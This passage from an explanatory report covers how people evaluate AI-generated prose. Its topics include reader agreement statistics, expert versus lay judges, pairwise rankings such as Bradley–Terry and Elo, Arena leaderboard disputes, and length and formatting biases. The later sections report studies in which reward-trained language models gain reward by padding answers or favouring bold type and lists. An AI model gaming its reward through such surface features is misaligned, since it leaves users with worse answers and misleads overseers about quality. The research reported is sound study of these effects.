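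An evaluator can also use the formula backwards. A few readers judge a sample of texts without talking to one another, and the evaluator works out how closely they correlate. To reach a target reliability $R$, the number of readers needed is then

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

For a target of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3, that is 9.3, so the evaluator should hire ten.

Published figures don't always make clear whether they describe one reader or a group. *Evaluating Psychological Research Reports*, a discussion of peer review, mentions ratings of conference papers with an average reported agreement of 0.62. That figure included the Spearman–Brown correction, and the uncorrected agreement was about 0.45. Someone who took 0.62 as the reliability of a single reviewer would hire too few reviewers.

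### When readers want different things

The formula treats every difference between readers as random error, but a reader who dislikes ornate prose today will probably dislike it next week. Suppose five of ten readers give an ornate paragraph 9 and a plain one 3, and the other five do the opposite. Both paragraphs average 6, although no reader gave either one a 6. A thousand readers with the same split would only make that average more precise. If the panel had seven readers who preferred the ornate paragraph and three who preferred the plain one, the ornate paragraph would average 7.2 and the plain one 4.8.

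To separate taste from error, the evaluator can ask readers to grade some of the texts again a few weeks later. If a reader's old and new grades correlate at 0.8, but their grades correlate with other readers' at only 0.3, most of the disagreement is stable taste, which needs a remedy other than averaging, such as reporting results separately for each group of readers. If the old and new grades correlate at only 0.35, the reader is mostly inconsistent, and averaging will help.

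Researchers who study creative writing have similarly argued that low agreement may reflect real variety in how people interpret language and need not mean bad data. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites Amidei and colleagues for this argument. They also recommended reporting correlations alongside agreement. Correlations are useful because a strict reader and a lenient one can grade every text differently and still rank the texts in the same order.

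Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, looked for a common taste in 10,794 choices that LMArena's users had made between chatbots' answers to creative and everyday requests. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested why someone might prefer each answer. A program then sorted these reasons into two groups by meaning. The groups had almost no relation to which answer had won, scoring 0.001 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. For example, users differed over whether they wanted long, detailed answers or short, direct ones.

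This fits the idea that users' tastes conflict, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a model generated the reasons, and the program could have grouped them by something irrelevant, such as subject. Opposite preferences could also come from one person, who might want a long answer about a legal problem and a short one about dinner. A check on 50 of the pairs may be more informative. Two independent annotators found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases, so most users were probably choosing between decent answers, where a small difference in taste can decide the choice.

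Such differences can almost reverse a ranking. Jia and colleagues had a reward model rank chatbots twice, once favouring longer answers and once favouring shorter ones. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.83, where −1 would be an exact reversal.

### Trained writers and lay readers

Readers differ most obviously in expertise. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) tested how much this matters. They recruited 28 writers, as well as 131 college-educated lay readers from Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Of the writers, 27 had completed or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American programme, and the other had a doctoral-level background in English.

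The writers first had to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Alice Munro, Cormac McCarthy and Han Kang. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. Three writers imitated each author in 200 to 450 words, for $75 a passage and with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of passages, one human and one AI, with matching content.

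The researchers also bought books by 30 living authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each author's work. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's words. They excluded the original of the passage that everyone had to imitate from the training data. This gave another 90 pairs.

Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair without knowing where the passages came from, and the majority decided. The experts came from the same 28 writers, and none judged their own work. The judges chose the better-written passage, and they also compared both passages with the author's original and chose the closer imitation.

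| Source of the AI text | Judges | Human text better written | Human text closer in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Experts | 82.7% | 72.0% |
| Prompted models | Lay readers | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Experts | 37.8% | 18.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Lay readers | 31.1% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred the human text to the prompted models' text, while lay readers slightly preferred the AI text. A developer who tested only the prompted models could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which group they asked. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI text in 62% of pairs, and the gap between them and lay readers almost closed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overly ornamental language that had helped experts recognise the AI text. The two conditions involved different authors and models, but this can't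 explain the reversal, because experts had preferred GPT-4o in only 12% of its pairs when it was prompted without fine-tuning.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's claim that lay readers consistently preferred AI writing is too strong for the prompted models. Those readers split 44% to 56% over 150 pairs, and tossing a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The experts' 62% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, or slightly more allowing for each author appearing in three pairs.

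The experts also agreed with each other more about writing quality (kappa between 0.41 and 0.67) than the lay readers did (between 0.07 and 0.22). If we treat these kappas roughly as correlations, five lay readers at 0.15 have a combined reliability of 0.47, which is less than one expert's at 0.54. Three experts reach 0.78. The study paid each reader $75 for judging ten pairs, so the three experts cost less than the five lay readers, at $22.50 a pair compared with $37.50.

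The judges had to explain each choice in two to five sentences and point to specific passages. Lay readers usually praised writing that "flows well" or was "easier to follow", and they called passages moving or beautiful without explaining why. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. The experts' explanations were longer, averaging 126 words against the lay readers' 79, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the details revealed about a character, and whether the imagery served the theme.

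Experts often picked out the same detail independently. Two criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining feelings that the characters' actions had already made plain. Two others cited the same simile, about a blue, tulip-shaped pot, as a reason to prefer one imitation of Cheryl Strayed. These overlaps suggest their agreement came from reading the text closely.

But the experts may also have agreed because they had learned the same taste. Nearly all came from American MFA programmes, and one told the researchers that students arrive having read "all the same books". Another compared the programmes' "homogenizing impulse" with that of AI. Editors in Lagos or romance novelists might agree among themselves just as much but prefer different passages. High agreement within a group shows that its members share a standard, but the evaluator still has to decide whether that standard suits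 the task.

Lay readers are the right judges of a chatbot that explains tax rules, where being easier to follow is a good reason to prefer a text. A panel that marks down every long sentence would be unsuitable for judging a model meant to help novelists. If both lay and literary readers matter, the evaluator should report their results separately, because a combined figure depends on how many of each took part.

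The study can't settle whether AI writes better than people. The passages were at most 450 words long, too short to test plot or structure. The human passages came from young writers imitating other authors, and good writers may be poor mimics. The authors they imitated did not take part, because readers might have recognised their work. The models date from 2024. Only 28 experts took part, partly because some writers refused to work with AI researchers.

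### Why reported agreement varies so much

Studies of AI writing report anything from close agreement between readers to less agreement than chance would produce. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87 between people scoring texts in a test of how well models draft and edit. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), which examined whether extra training had made a small model's stories more creative, reports a kappa of −0.167 for quality. The difference has a lot to do with what each team asked its readers to do.

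Feng and colleagues hired 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing, trained them on written guidelines and had them score 200 sets of nine texts on a scale of 1 to 5. Two annotators scored each text, and each annotator read all nine texts in a set. For the task of filling a gap in an article, the guidelines included a sample answer that counted as a 4. A text with a factual error, pointless repetition or a stray foreign word had to score below 3. Much of the agreement between annotators may therefore be about faults that almost anyone can spot.

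The nine models probably differed a lot too. They came from a group of 14 whose average scores from a model judge for writing a complete text ranged from 3.5 to 7.7 out of 10. Readers agree more easily when the texts differ widely in quality. If the true quality of the texts has a variance of 4 and a reader's error has a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If the same reader, with the same error, compares texts from similar models and the variance in quality is only 0.5, reliability falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

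*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found this effect when experts compared systems that write long, researched answers. Agreement was fairly low across six systems, several of which were similar in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the analysis included only three systems (one good, one middling and one poor).

In a harder task, Sahu and colleagues showed three students with technical backgrounds five short stories from the original model next to five from the retrained one, and asked them to choose the better set for quality, diversity and creativity. On automatic measures, the original was slightly more coherent and the retrained model slightly more fluent. The students had to weigh coherence against fluency across ten stories, and two sensible people could easily weigh them differently.

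Only 14 prompts went to all three annotators, so the estimate is also very imprecise. With two annotators and evenly split choices, changing one answer moves kappa by 0.14. Kappa can be negative even when annotators mostly agree. If two annotators each preferred the same model on 12 of the 14 prompts, but made their two exceptions on different prompts, they would agree on ten and their kappa would be −0.167. Other patterns of answers, with more serious disagreement, would give the same kappa.

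The same annotators, judging the same stories, reached a kappa of 0.720 for creativity and 0.417 for diversity, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the lower agreement on diversity. The instructions defined creativity for them, which probably helped. Sahu and colleagues left quality out of their human results and relied on automatic scores for it. That is understandable with so little data, but human judgements are also needed to show that an automatic score measures quality. A larger sample and a clearer question would have been more useful.

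Better instructions can raise reliability without improving validity, though. The 0.71 in *RAVEL* shows that trained people can apply its guide consistently, but readers without the guide might not enjoy the high-scoring texts.

### How much agreement to expect

Readers agree more about some qualities of writing than others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from many earlier studies. Some are kappas and others are Krippendorff's alphas, a similar measure that also corrects for chance and works with any number of readers.

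| Judgement | Readers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an improvised line accepts and extends the previous one | Crowd workers | 0.74 |
| Theme of a story | Experts | 0.66 |
| Voice | Experts | 0.44 |
| Originality | Experts | 0.40–0.41 |
| Pacing | Experts | 0.39 |
| Coherence of a story | Experts | 0.27 |
| How funny a joke is | Joke writers | 0.40 |
| How funny a text is | Crowd workers | 0.12 |
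| Quality of an argument | Experts | 0.22 at most |

The studies used different texts and scales, so small differences between rows mean little. The joke writers agreed more than the crowd did, which fits what Chakrabarty and Dhillon found, but the two groups also judged different material. The low agreement on argument quality is surprising, because logic seems less a matter of taste than voice. Even the two raters who agreed best reached only 0.35 to 0.39. Perhaps people find it hard to separate a good argument from a conclusion they like.

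Low agreement between readers also limits how well any other judge, human or machine, can match them. Even a judge who always gave the shared verdict would not agree fully with any one reader, because that reader's grades contain error. The highest possible correlation with a set of grades is the square root of their reliability. For one reader from the 1961 study, it is $\sqrt{0.31}$, or about 0.56. For the average of ten such readers, whose reliability is 0.82, it is about 0.90.

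This affects what we can conclude when a program agrees with a person as well as another person does. In the 1961 study, such a program would have had a correlation of 0.31 with a reader, while a perfect judge could have reached 0.56. A program might also beat 0.31 just by making fewer random errors than people do, without understanding writing any better. Comparing the program with the average of a large panel is a much harder test, and the panel's reliability should appear next to the result. Where readers have different tastes, no single verdict can match them all.

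### Pay and slow reading

None of the studies here compares paying readers per item with paying them by the hour, so they don't test whether per-item pay makes readers hurry. Some of their figures show how strong the incentive to hurry could be.

Feng and colleagues paid $10 for each set of nine texts. If the models' English texts were about as long as the human examples, a set of complete texts came to roughly 11,000 words. At 240 words a minute, an annotator would take about 45 minutes to read the set once and would earn $13 an hour, not counting time spent scoring. A set from the gap-filling task, including the article around the gap, would take about 15 minutes to read, so the annotator would earn $40 an hour. To earn as much per hour from the complete texts, an annotator would have to skim them.

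Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, reports an old criticism of people who score exam essays, that they read quickly and let their first impressions decide. Some of the trained writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study suspected themselves of something similar. After learning that they had preferred AI texts, one worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen "the easier" passage over the more unusual one. Another thought that first reactions often take over when people read short pieces without context. Both were paid a fixed fee per batch, but they might have read the same way for an hourly wage.

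*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of careful reading. It recorded how people read two chatbot responses before choosing one. Re-reading was significantly more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. Careful reading may lead people to the same conclusion, but the difficulty of the pairs could also explain part of the pattern, since a reader who can't decide will keep switching.

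Readers who skim can still agree closely if they all reward the same visible features, such as headings or a confident opening, so high agreement doesn't show that they read carefully. To test the effect of haste, an evaluator could randomly assign readers to be paid by the item or by the hour, give both groups the same texts, and see whose judgments come closer to those of a panel of editors with plenty of time. An easier precaution is to ask readers to quote the words that decided their choice, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon did, although their lay readers often ignored the request.

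## Comparing texts in pairs and turning the choices into a ranking

When readers only choose the better of two texts, it doesn't matter whether they are strict or lenient. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *UniCreative* that a score of 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference, and that scores vary with how hard the prompt is. If both texts answer the same prompt, its difficulty affects them equally.

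The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to turn such choices into measurements. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that a reader's impression of the same text varies from one occasion to the next. He defined a scale of excellence on which these impressions form a normal distribution around a typical value. If two texts are far apart on the scale, a reader almost always prefers the better one. If they are close, the impressions overlap and the reader sometimes picks the other, so the share of choices shows how far apart they are. In the simplest case, impressions of every text vary independently and by the same amount, and the distance is

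$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x$$

where $x$ is the point on a standard normal distribution that corresponds to the first text's share of the choices. For a text that wins 60% of the time, $x$ is 0.25, so it is 0.36 better, measured in standard deviations of a reader's impression of a single text.

Thurstone intended his method for handwriting and English composition as well as weights and shades of grey. Teachers and examiners now call it comparative judgement. *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system* (Pollitt and Elliott, 2003) describes how British examiners stopped judging each script against a mental standard and instead chose the better of two. A statistical analysis of these choices then placed all the scripts on one scale. Pollitt (2004) also presented a conference paper on exam marking, *Let's stop marking exams*.

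*The reliabilities of three potential methods of capturing expert judgement*, a Cambridge Assessment study, tested examiners both ways. When they graded scripts one at a time, fewer than 40% of the history grades and 25% of the physics grades matched the originals. When they compared scripts in pairs, they put 66% of the history pairs and 78% of the physics pairs in the right order. This makes pairs look better than they are, because guessing gets half of all pairs right and far fewer grades. (With lawyers judging legal documents, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, also found pairs more accurate than rubrics.)

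*Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, used this method in a large public test of language models. Users of the website, later called LMArena and now Arena, enter a request, see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The paper reported 240,000 votes. By June 2026, the site had collected more than 82 million across all its rankings, according to Arena (2026).

### Running a comparison

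A developer who wants to know whether a new model writes better than the old one could proceed like this:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the work people will give the model. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, collects ordinary requests such as bedtime stories and emails to landlords. It adds harder ones, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.
2. Have both models answer every prompt, remove anything that identifies them, and put the answers in random order. Arena counts only votes that users cast before they see the models' names, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. Random order matters because people may favour one side of the screen.
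3. Set the question. "Which is better?" lets readers weigh accuracy against style as they please. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) instead had reviewers say separately which text followed the instructions better and which was better written.
4. Decide whether to allow ties. Thurstone's method doesn't. If undecided readers guess at random, forcing them to choose leaves the average result the same and only adds noise, but they may instead pick the longer text or the one on the left. *SciArena* (2025), a ranking based on scientific questions, allows ties and counts each as half a win for both sides.
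5. Ask for a reason. It shows what the reader noticed, although people can also invent reasons afterwards. One of Surge's experts faulted a losing story for clichés, including lonely old ladies. The winning story is also about a lonely old lady.
6. Fit a statistical model to the choices to obtain a rating for each language model.

When evaluators compare only two models, they hardly need to turn the choices into a ranking, because the share of wins is the result. But 35 models make 595 pairs, and most evaluators can't collect enough votes on each.

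### Bradley–Terry and Elo

Most current rankings use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one number, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If A and B have equal ratings, A has a 50% chance of beating B. If A's rating is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. The difference in ratings, $a-b$, is the natural logarithm of A's odds of beating B, so multiplying A's odds against B by B's odds against C gives A's odds against C. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2. If B beats C equally often, A's odds against C should be 9 to 4, or about 69%. An evaluator can therefore rank models that were never compared directly, provided that enough comparisons link them. A computer finds the ratings that make all the recorded choices most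 probable.

Leaderboards usually convert these ratings to the Elo scale, which comes from chess, by multiplying them by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a leaderboard can centre its scores on 1,000 or any other number.

The original Elo system instead adjusts two players' ratings after every game. In the rule given by *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026), the winner gains $K(1-E)$ points, where $E$ is the winner's expected chance of winning and $K$ is a constant, here 32, and the loser drops by the same amount. Suppose two models start at 1,000 and each win one vote against the other. The first winner rises to 1,016 and the other falls to 984. After the second vote they stand at 998.5 and 1,001.5, so the later winner is ahead only because of the order of the votes. Fitting all the votes at once avoids this.

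### Sixty wins in a hundred

Suppose the new model wins 60 of 100 comparisons. The log-odds gap is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, which is 70 Elo points. The standard error of the 60% is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, or roughly 3 to 144 Elo points. The new model is probably better, but its lead could be negligible or very large.

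Smaller gaps need far more votes. The last column here gives the number at which the expected 95% interval just excludes a tie:

| True gap in Elo points | Expected share of votes | Votes between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |
| 70 | 59.9% | 93 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 29,000 |

Even then, chance will hide the gap about half the time. Raising the odds of detecting it to 80% takes twice as many votes.

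These figures assume independent votes, but small writing leaderboards often collect many votes on few texts. If ten readers each judge the same ten pairs, and votes on the same pair correlate at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The 100 votes then give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −22 and 175 points. Because that interval includes zero, the developer can no longer say which model is better. Adding prompts would help more than adding readers for the same ten pairs.

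A leaderboard that ranks a dozen models on a few hundred votes can separate good models from bad ones, but probably can't order the top five. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks models by how repetitive their writing is and also runs a small arena. It sensibly treats the arena as only a limited check on the main ranking, because the arena has few votes and updates its ratings one vote at a time.

### Two rankings of AI writing in 2026

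On 22 November 2026, Arena's creative writing category listed 425 models and about 1.5 million votes (Arena, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,518 each. These four are practically tied. Fable 5.2's 4-point lead means it would win 50.6% of votes against Argon, and if each model had about the average number of votes, roughly 7,100, its score would be uncertain by about 8 points either way.

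OpenAI had no model in the top 15. GPT-4.5 was 71st and GPT-5.2 on its high setting was 145th. This fits the complaints that Altman answered in January, although a small difference in score can mean a large difference in rank this far down the list.

In Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, professional writers, including screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, judge creative, business and everyday writing and explain their choices. Surge based its first ranking on more than 5,000 blind comparisons. A later ranking of 35 models, the newest from the summer of 2026, put Claude Fable 5 first with 1,118 points (interval 1,097 to 1,139), followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1,069.

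*LMArena's Ranking Method* describes how to convert such intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In Surge's table, Gemini 3.6 Flash has an interval of 1,053 to 1,097, so by this method it could rank anywhere from 1st to 14th.

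Four of the models appear near the top of both rankings:

| Model | Arena | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,501 | 1,118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 | 1,046 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,489 | 1,038 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,484 | 1,054 |

Fable 5 leads Opus 4.6 by 3 points on Arena and by 72 on Surge. Different prompts and model settings may explain some of the difference, but careless votes would also shrink Arena's gaps. If 70% of careful readers prefer one model, its lead is 147 points. If half of all voters instead choose at random between the same texts, its share falls to 60% and its lead to 70 points.

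Ratings also depend on which other models take part. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page about a story-writing test, points out that a model's rating can change without its stories changing. If every model's prose got worse by the same amount, the ratings would stay the same. An evaluator could detect the decline by keeping a fixed set of human texts in the comparison.

Arena often changes its method and records the changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting those votes. The votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for both biases. It also adjusts for length and formatting by default, as *RSI Arena* (2026) notes. Since July 2026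 it has published automatic scores for use while human votes accumulate, so anyone quoting a new model's score should check whether it is automatic or based on human votes.

### Circular preferences and divided tastes

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reasonable people can easily produce one. Imagine a plain, an ornate and a comic wedding speech, and three readers:

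| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Ornate | Comic |
| 2 | Ornate | Comic | Plain |
| 3 | Comic | Plain | Ornate |

Two of the three readers prefer the plain speech to the ornate one, two prefer the ornate to the comic, and two prefer the comic to the plain. In a large group split this way, each speech would win half its comparisons overall, so the model would give all three the same rating and predict a 50 to 50 split for every pair, although the actual split is 67 to 33. A single reader's preferences can also form a cycle if they judge one pair on humour and the next on clarity.

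An evaluator can look for circles by comparing the predicted share of votes for each pair with the actual share. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone considered such checks of internal consistency a strength of his method, since its unit is "frankly subjective". Small samples can also mislead, because three equally good texts will form a circle by chance a quarter of the time if one vote decides each pair. None of the studies here measures how often comparisons of prose produce circles that are not due to chance.

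A ranking can misrepresent readers even when their preferences don't form a circle. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, imagine two populations of users ranking six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them from a down to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, tastes vary more, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The votes on each pair of models split the same way in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same, from a to f. Its top three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

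Checking the predictions would reveal a problem. If each model beats the next 60% of the time, a should beat f about 88% of the time, but it wins only 60%. The same mismatch appears in both populations, so telling them apart requires several votes from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose instead that, for any cut-off $k$, no more than about $1/k$ of users should prefer the same excluded model to everything in the top $k$. In the divided population, 40% prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so f should move up. Using data from LMArena, they found that the ordinary ranking can break this rule and that their own method comes much closer to satisfying it. For prose, a separate ranking for each group of readers may be a simpler remedy. Thurstone warned against assuming a single distribution for a group "split in some curious way".

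Gârbacea and colleagues computed a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena, and compared it with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 using Bradley–Terry and 0.43 using Elo. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

That goes further than the data allow. The average voter asked about 59 questions, and the full set had 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per voter. With so few votes, a model that happens to win every time gets an infinite Bradley–Terry rating, whereas Elo moves it only a few steps. The same votes produced both 0.04 and 0.43, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement reflects stable taste.

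### Voters and prompts

Arena's voters are self-selected, and they choose the prompts. The comparisons Arena takes from ordinary chats contain more coding and more long, difficult requests than its other data. Its creative writing category addresses part of this problem but still mixes limericks with novel chapters.

The mix of requests can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes on poems and 40% on letters. On a site where three quarters of the requests are for poems and the rest are for letters, it wins 62.5% overall. In an office with the opposite mix, it would win 47.5%. A company choosing a model for its letters should reweight the votes or collect its own.

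Surge argues that Arena's users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and reward confident, polished answers. It supports this with examples rather than reading times, and it is promoting a rival ranking. Arena defends open voting by arguing that good evaluation should reflect people's varied experience and "not just expert opinion". Arena's voters also know what they wanted because they wrote the request, while Surge's judges have to guess. For literary fiction, the experts' greater agreement with each other, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured, seems to matter more.

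### Developers who tune to the arena

A company can submit several versions of a model to Arena under code names before a release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. They argued that testing many versions and publishing only the best inflates a company's score. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

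Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated that testing 50 versions inflates the best one's score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this inflation shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of 14 points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score about 2.2 standard errors too high. Inflation of this size is small compared with the differences across the whole table, but larger than the 7 points between first and fourth place for creative writing.

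New votes remove luck but not the advantage a company gains by choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena regards such selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, which is true to the extent that those voters want what other users want. But Arena objected in the case of Llama 4, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The ordinary Llama 4 Maverick now ranks 237th for creative writing on Arena and 34th of 35 on Surge's list.

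Singh and colleagues also objected that some companies receive far more of Arena's data than others, estimating OpenAI's share at 20.4% and Google's at 19.2%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that a model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't establish how large the effect on human votes would be.

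The two sides also defined open models differently. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to its critics. Singh and colleagues' figure was 8.9%, but it covers only fully open-source models. They list models with public weights separately, at 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. According to its FAQ, Arena still publishes a score only if the company releases the model.

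### Short texts and long ones

People can compare two paragraphs in a minute, so evaluators tend to use short texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used excerpts of at most 450 words. The texts were even shorter in a New York Times quiz described by SmarterX, where readers chose between passages by Claude Opus 4.5 and a few sentences by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI's writing.

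The number of readers makes that percentage very precise, but the human passages came from only five authors. The writer Ben Mauk objected that literature doesn't work in isolated paragraphs. McCarthy's sentences depend partly on what the previous hundred pages have established, so they lose something when excerpted that a passage generated for a quiz does not.

Some faults appear only in longer texts. Surge describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls off a chair. Voters who skim or see only the first page will miss this. Comparing longer texts would test for such faults, but reading two 5,000-word stories takes about 40 minutes at 240 words a minute. A hundred comparisons would take about 70 hours, and if the result were 60 to 40, the interval for the rating difference would still run from 3 to 144 points.

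## Separating style from length, formatting and familiarity

A developer whose new model wins 60 of 100 comparisons still doesn't know why readers preferred it. They may have liked the prose, longer answers, a tidier layout or familiar phrases, and they could notice the last three without reading closely.

Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong habit. If readers choose the longer answer a little more often, a reward model can learn that preference more easily than it can learn why one sentence has a better rhythm than another. Adding words then becomes the easiest way for the language model to get a higher reward.

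### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced this process in small Llama models using three sets of preferences. The first came from people comparing answers to general questions, and the second from upvotes on a technical forum. The third consisted of pairs of conversational replies written by a model, with one reply in each pair meant to be better.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
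|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For general questions, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely and the trained model's answers more than doubled in length. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Almost all the improvement in reward on general questions disappeared under this comparison. The technical answers were already close to the maximum length, which probably explains why more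 of their gain came from something other than length.

The exaggeration seems to arise because most preferences are hard to learn. For most pairs, the reward model could barely separate the two answers. It was most confident about pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The formula did about as well as the ordinary reward model, which was trained on thousands of preferences. Language models simulating annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56%, 59% and 64% of cases on the three tasks, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the ordinary reward model.

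The annotators' preference for longer answers can't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text for general questions and conversation, but those answers won only 48% and 52% of the time, respectively. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, rewarding length accidentally improved the content a little.

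Balancing the data so that longer answers didn't win more often helped only with technical answers, which shrank to 148 tokens. The annotators preferred these to the ordinary trained model's answers 57% of the time. For conversation, balancing hardly weakened the link between length and reward.

These were weak models by today's standards, but the preference for length appears in later data too. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. But Clark and colleagues' results suggest that some recent training pushes models to compress their prose, so an evaluator should measure the difference in length rather than assume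 its direction.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers that contained bold type, a list or some other visible feature and removed only that feature. This gave 200 pairs per feature with identical content. A judge that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 76%. One reward model chose bold type 98% of the time but lists only about half the time.

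This test was not run on people. In Chatbot Arena votes, people also tended to choose answers with more bold type and lists, though the tendency was weaker than GPT-4's in similar data. But those answers also differed in content, and a model that formats carefully may also be better informed.

A second experiment measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with at most 71,600 pairs of answers and deleted every example containing lists. The reward model they trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. Then they added pairs in which the version with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold type raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs were probably so effective because the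 two answers in each differed only in formatting.

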